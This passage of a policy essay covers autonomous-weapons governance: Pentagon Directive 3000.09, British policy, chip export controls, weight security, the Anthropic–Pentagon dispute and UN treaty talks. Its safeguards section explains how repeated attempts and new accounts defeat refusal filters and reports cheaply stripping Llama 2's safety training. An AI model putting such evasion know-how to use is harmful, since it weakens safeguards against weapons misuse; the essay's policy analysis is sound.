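The directive's weakness is that the Pentagon can set it aside. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. Because the directive is the department's own rule rather than a law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board also appears able to waive it.

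President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon must then review it every year and ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this fairly obscure document became the centre of an argument in Washington.

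It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, let alone what it changed. In 2023 the department announced the new version publicly in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* and presented it as proof of its commitment to transparency. Congress may know more than the public this time, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

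A good update would define terms clearly enough to settle cases like Tan's scattered tanks, where it is unclear whether a human chose the targets. But better definitions won't help much if the senior reviewers lack reliable test results, and Hegseth has cut the office that checks the tests.

### Britain's promise without a definition

British policy sounds stricter. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. It considers weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

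In December 2023 a House of Lords committee pointed out in *Proceed with Caution* that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee wanted one, along with a ban on AI in nuclear command and a larger role for Parliament. The government declined to adopt a definition, saying that a narrow one could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks.

This leaves Britain with a firm promise about a category of weapons it hasn't defined. The American directive makes a weaker promise, but officials can use it to decide whether a particular weapon needs a review. The Ministry of Defence partly addressed this in 2024 by requiring its main organizations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. That makes it somebody's job to object, but it doesn't settle which weapons are prohibited.

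### Chips for training and chips for drones

Export controls slow the development of frontier models, and with it the weapons work they can be used for. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has tightened and loosened the limits several times since.

The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. But smugglers also evade the controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

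Chip controls do much less against open-weight models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold it. Customs officers have little hope of keeping eight chips from everyone who wants them, even if they might stop a rival from assembling 100,000.

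Ordinary electronics are even harder to control. The United States and its allies ban selling Russia dozens of kinds of parts that investigators have found in Russian weapons. Russia still buys them through resellers, though it pays more. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods shipped from China to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for the same goods shipped elsewhere.

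An 87 percent price increase on a $300 guidance computer would work like a tax, adding $261 to the cost of each drone. That is 0.7 percent of the cost of a $35,000 Shahed and 17 percent of the cost of a $1,500 attack drone. Russia could afford fewer small drones, but it could still put the technology in all of them. An armed group that needs only fifty computers could probably just pay the higher price.

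### Keeping the weights from thieves

A company that wants to protect a model's weights can give fewer employees access to them, encrypt them, and keep them on machines that can run the model without letting anyone read the file. It can also limit how fast data leaves its secure computers. If the weights take up one terabyte and no more than one megabyte can leave per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy them, which gives the security staff time to notice.

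RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. The lowest keeps out amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs, and the fifth should withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states. The RAND researchers thought that no company could reach the fifth level soon without government help. Good security should therefore stop armed groups and most rogue states from stealing a model themselves. It may not stop China or Russia, and either could pass on a model it stole.

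People with authorized access are also a danger. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. He took the files, which didn't include a model's weights, while he was employed at Google and secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

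None of this applies to weights that a company publishes on purpose. A licence can forbid military use, but nobody can enforce it on a private computer. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on a version of Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited it. The remedy would be to publish dangerous models later or not at all, but Western governments can't impose that alone because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

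### What developers can block

When people use a model on its developer's servers, the developer can train it to refuse weapons work, screen prompts and outputs, and close accounts. These safeguards help, but they can come too late. Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell that used Claude only after the cell had obtained useful software.

A simple calculation shows why closing accounts matters so much. Suppose a weapons project needs 20 separate pieces of help and safeguards block 80 percent of requests at random.

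| Attempts allowed for each piece | Chance of getting one piece | Chance of getting all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost zero |
| 5 | 67% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% |

The filter is equally good in every row, but the time a user can keep trying before somebody notices varies. Real teams can do better than these numbers suggest, because they can open new accounts or write the missing pieces themselves. The safeguards therefore mostly slow down people who depend heavily on the model, including many armed groups and some small states. They do less to slow a great power, which has its own engineers and models.

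The developer of an open-weight model can't close a user's account, and users can remove the model's training to refuse. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

Stricter blocking also hinders legitimate users, because guidance software for a crop-spraying drone resembles that for an attack drone. A developer that refuses every doubtful request will turn away farmers and, quite possibly, engineers working on interceptors.

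### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic also restricted its own government, with its limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion:

- On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses.
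- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The air campaign against Iran, which relied partly on Claude, began between the refusal and the determination.

Amodei argued in a public statement that frontier models weren't yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. He was therefore asking for a delay on weapons, whereas he objected to mass surveillance on principle.

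The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use, but it objected to letting a company decide. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the more practical argument that armed forces face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

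That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, but it doesn't explain why the government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, as Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) set out, so two courts took up the dispute. They reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI.

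In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, which it traced to Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses, in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

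On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

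Anthropic's refusal has done little so far to slow the fielding of autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon soon found other suppliers, including OpenAI, which reached an agreement within days. The contract language OpenAI published permits all lawful purposes but forbids using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This ban may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment and often doesn't require human control.

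A limit of this kind would work better if every leading company adopted it or Congress wrote it into law. A law would also address the Pentagon's objection, because elected politicians would be setting the limit.

### The UN talks after November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed this for the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

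The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons. It told its expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

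The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, a proposal would pass about 28 percent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). In this case, the United States and Russia objected deliberately.

The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador's complaint that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference gave no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

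The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants states to limit what kinds of target they can attack, where and for how long they can operate, and to ensure that people can step in. Under these rules, armies could keep a supervised gun that shoots down missiles but could not use a swarm that hunts soldiers through a town.

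The new mandate has some value, because an expert group that has to draft a text must at least write down where its members disagree. But it imposes no limit on anyone before 2028 at the earliest, and Russia could go through many generations of drones in two years.

### Declarations and the Manchester Compact

Governments that can't agree on a treaty sometimes sign a political declaration instead. In 2023 the United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI, and more than fifty countries have endorsed it. Those countries promise legal reviews, thorough testing, senior oversight of high-risk weapons and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is close to an international version of Directive 3000.09. It can spread these practices among allies, but it has no inspectors, and neither China nor Russia has joined.

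American enthusiasm has since faded. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles on military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Britain now wants to try a wider forum, the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use the country's 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

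The G20 is a reasonable choice because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. But it works by consensus, so the compact could be as vague as the declarations. The compact is also mainly about AI in general, so it may slow the development of frontier models without restricting drones. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking others to accept commitments that it has not yet put into its own law.

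Burnham's call for humans to always keep control of AI would carry more weight if the Ministry of Defence defined the weapons it promises not to build. Britain could do that without anyone else's consent.

### If rogue states ignore the rules

An obvious objection to all these rules is that rogue states and armed groups won't obey them, so a treaty could leave law-abiding countries with fewer weapons than their enemies. Supporters reply that rogue states rarely make everything themselves, so rules can restrict them by binding the countries and companies that supply them. Rules that restrain great powers also leave fewer advanced weapons for others to capture and copy.

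Some evidence supports this reply. In 1987 seven Western countries agreed to restrict exports of missile technology. At the time, Argentina was developing the Condor II missile with money from Egypt and Iraq. American pressure and the loss of foreign parts helped end the project in the early 1990s, and Iraq, which wasn't bound by the agreement, never got the missile.

Landmines are closer to drones, because they are cheap and almost anyone can make them. In the mid-1990s members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a ban, so Canada and others negotiated one outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet legal exports of anti-personnel mines almost stopped for decades, even from countries outside the treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route or go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by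 majority and voted 166 to 3 in 2024 to hold further talks on these weapons.

Support for the landmine ban also weakened when countries felt threatened. Russia laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. Armed groups kept making their own mines throughout.

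AI-guided drones would be harder to control by treaty than mines were. Russia is a leading user of these drones and a supplier to Iran, so restrictions on suppliers would not close that route unless Moscow accepted them. Negotiators have a better chance with China because it makes many of the parts, depends on Western markets, and has sometimes held back from military cooperation with Russia. If they can't get a ban on fielding these weapons, they could ask Beijing for a narrower promise, such as not to export complete drones or software that choose human targets by themselves. Ukraine could accept that rule without giving up any of the weapons it uses to defend itself.
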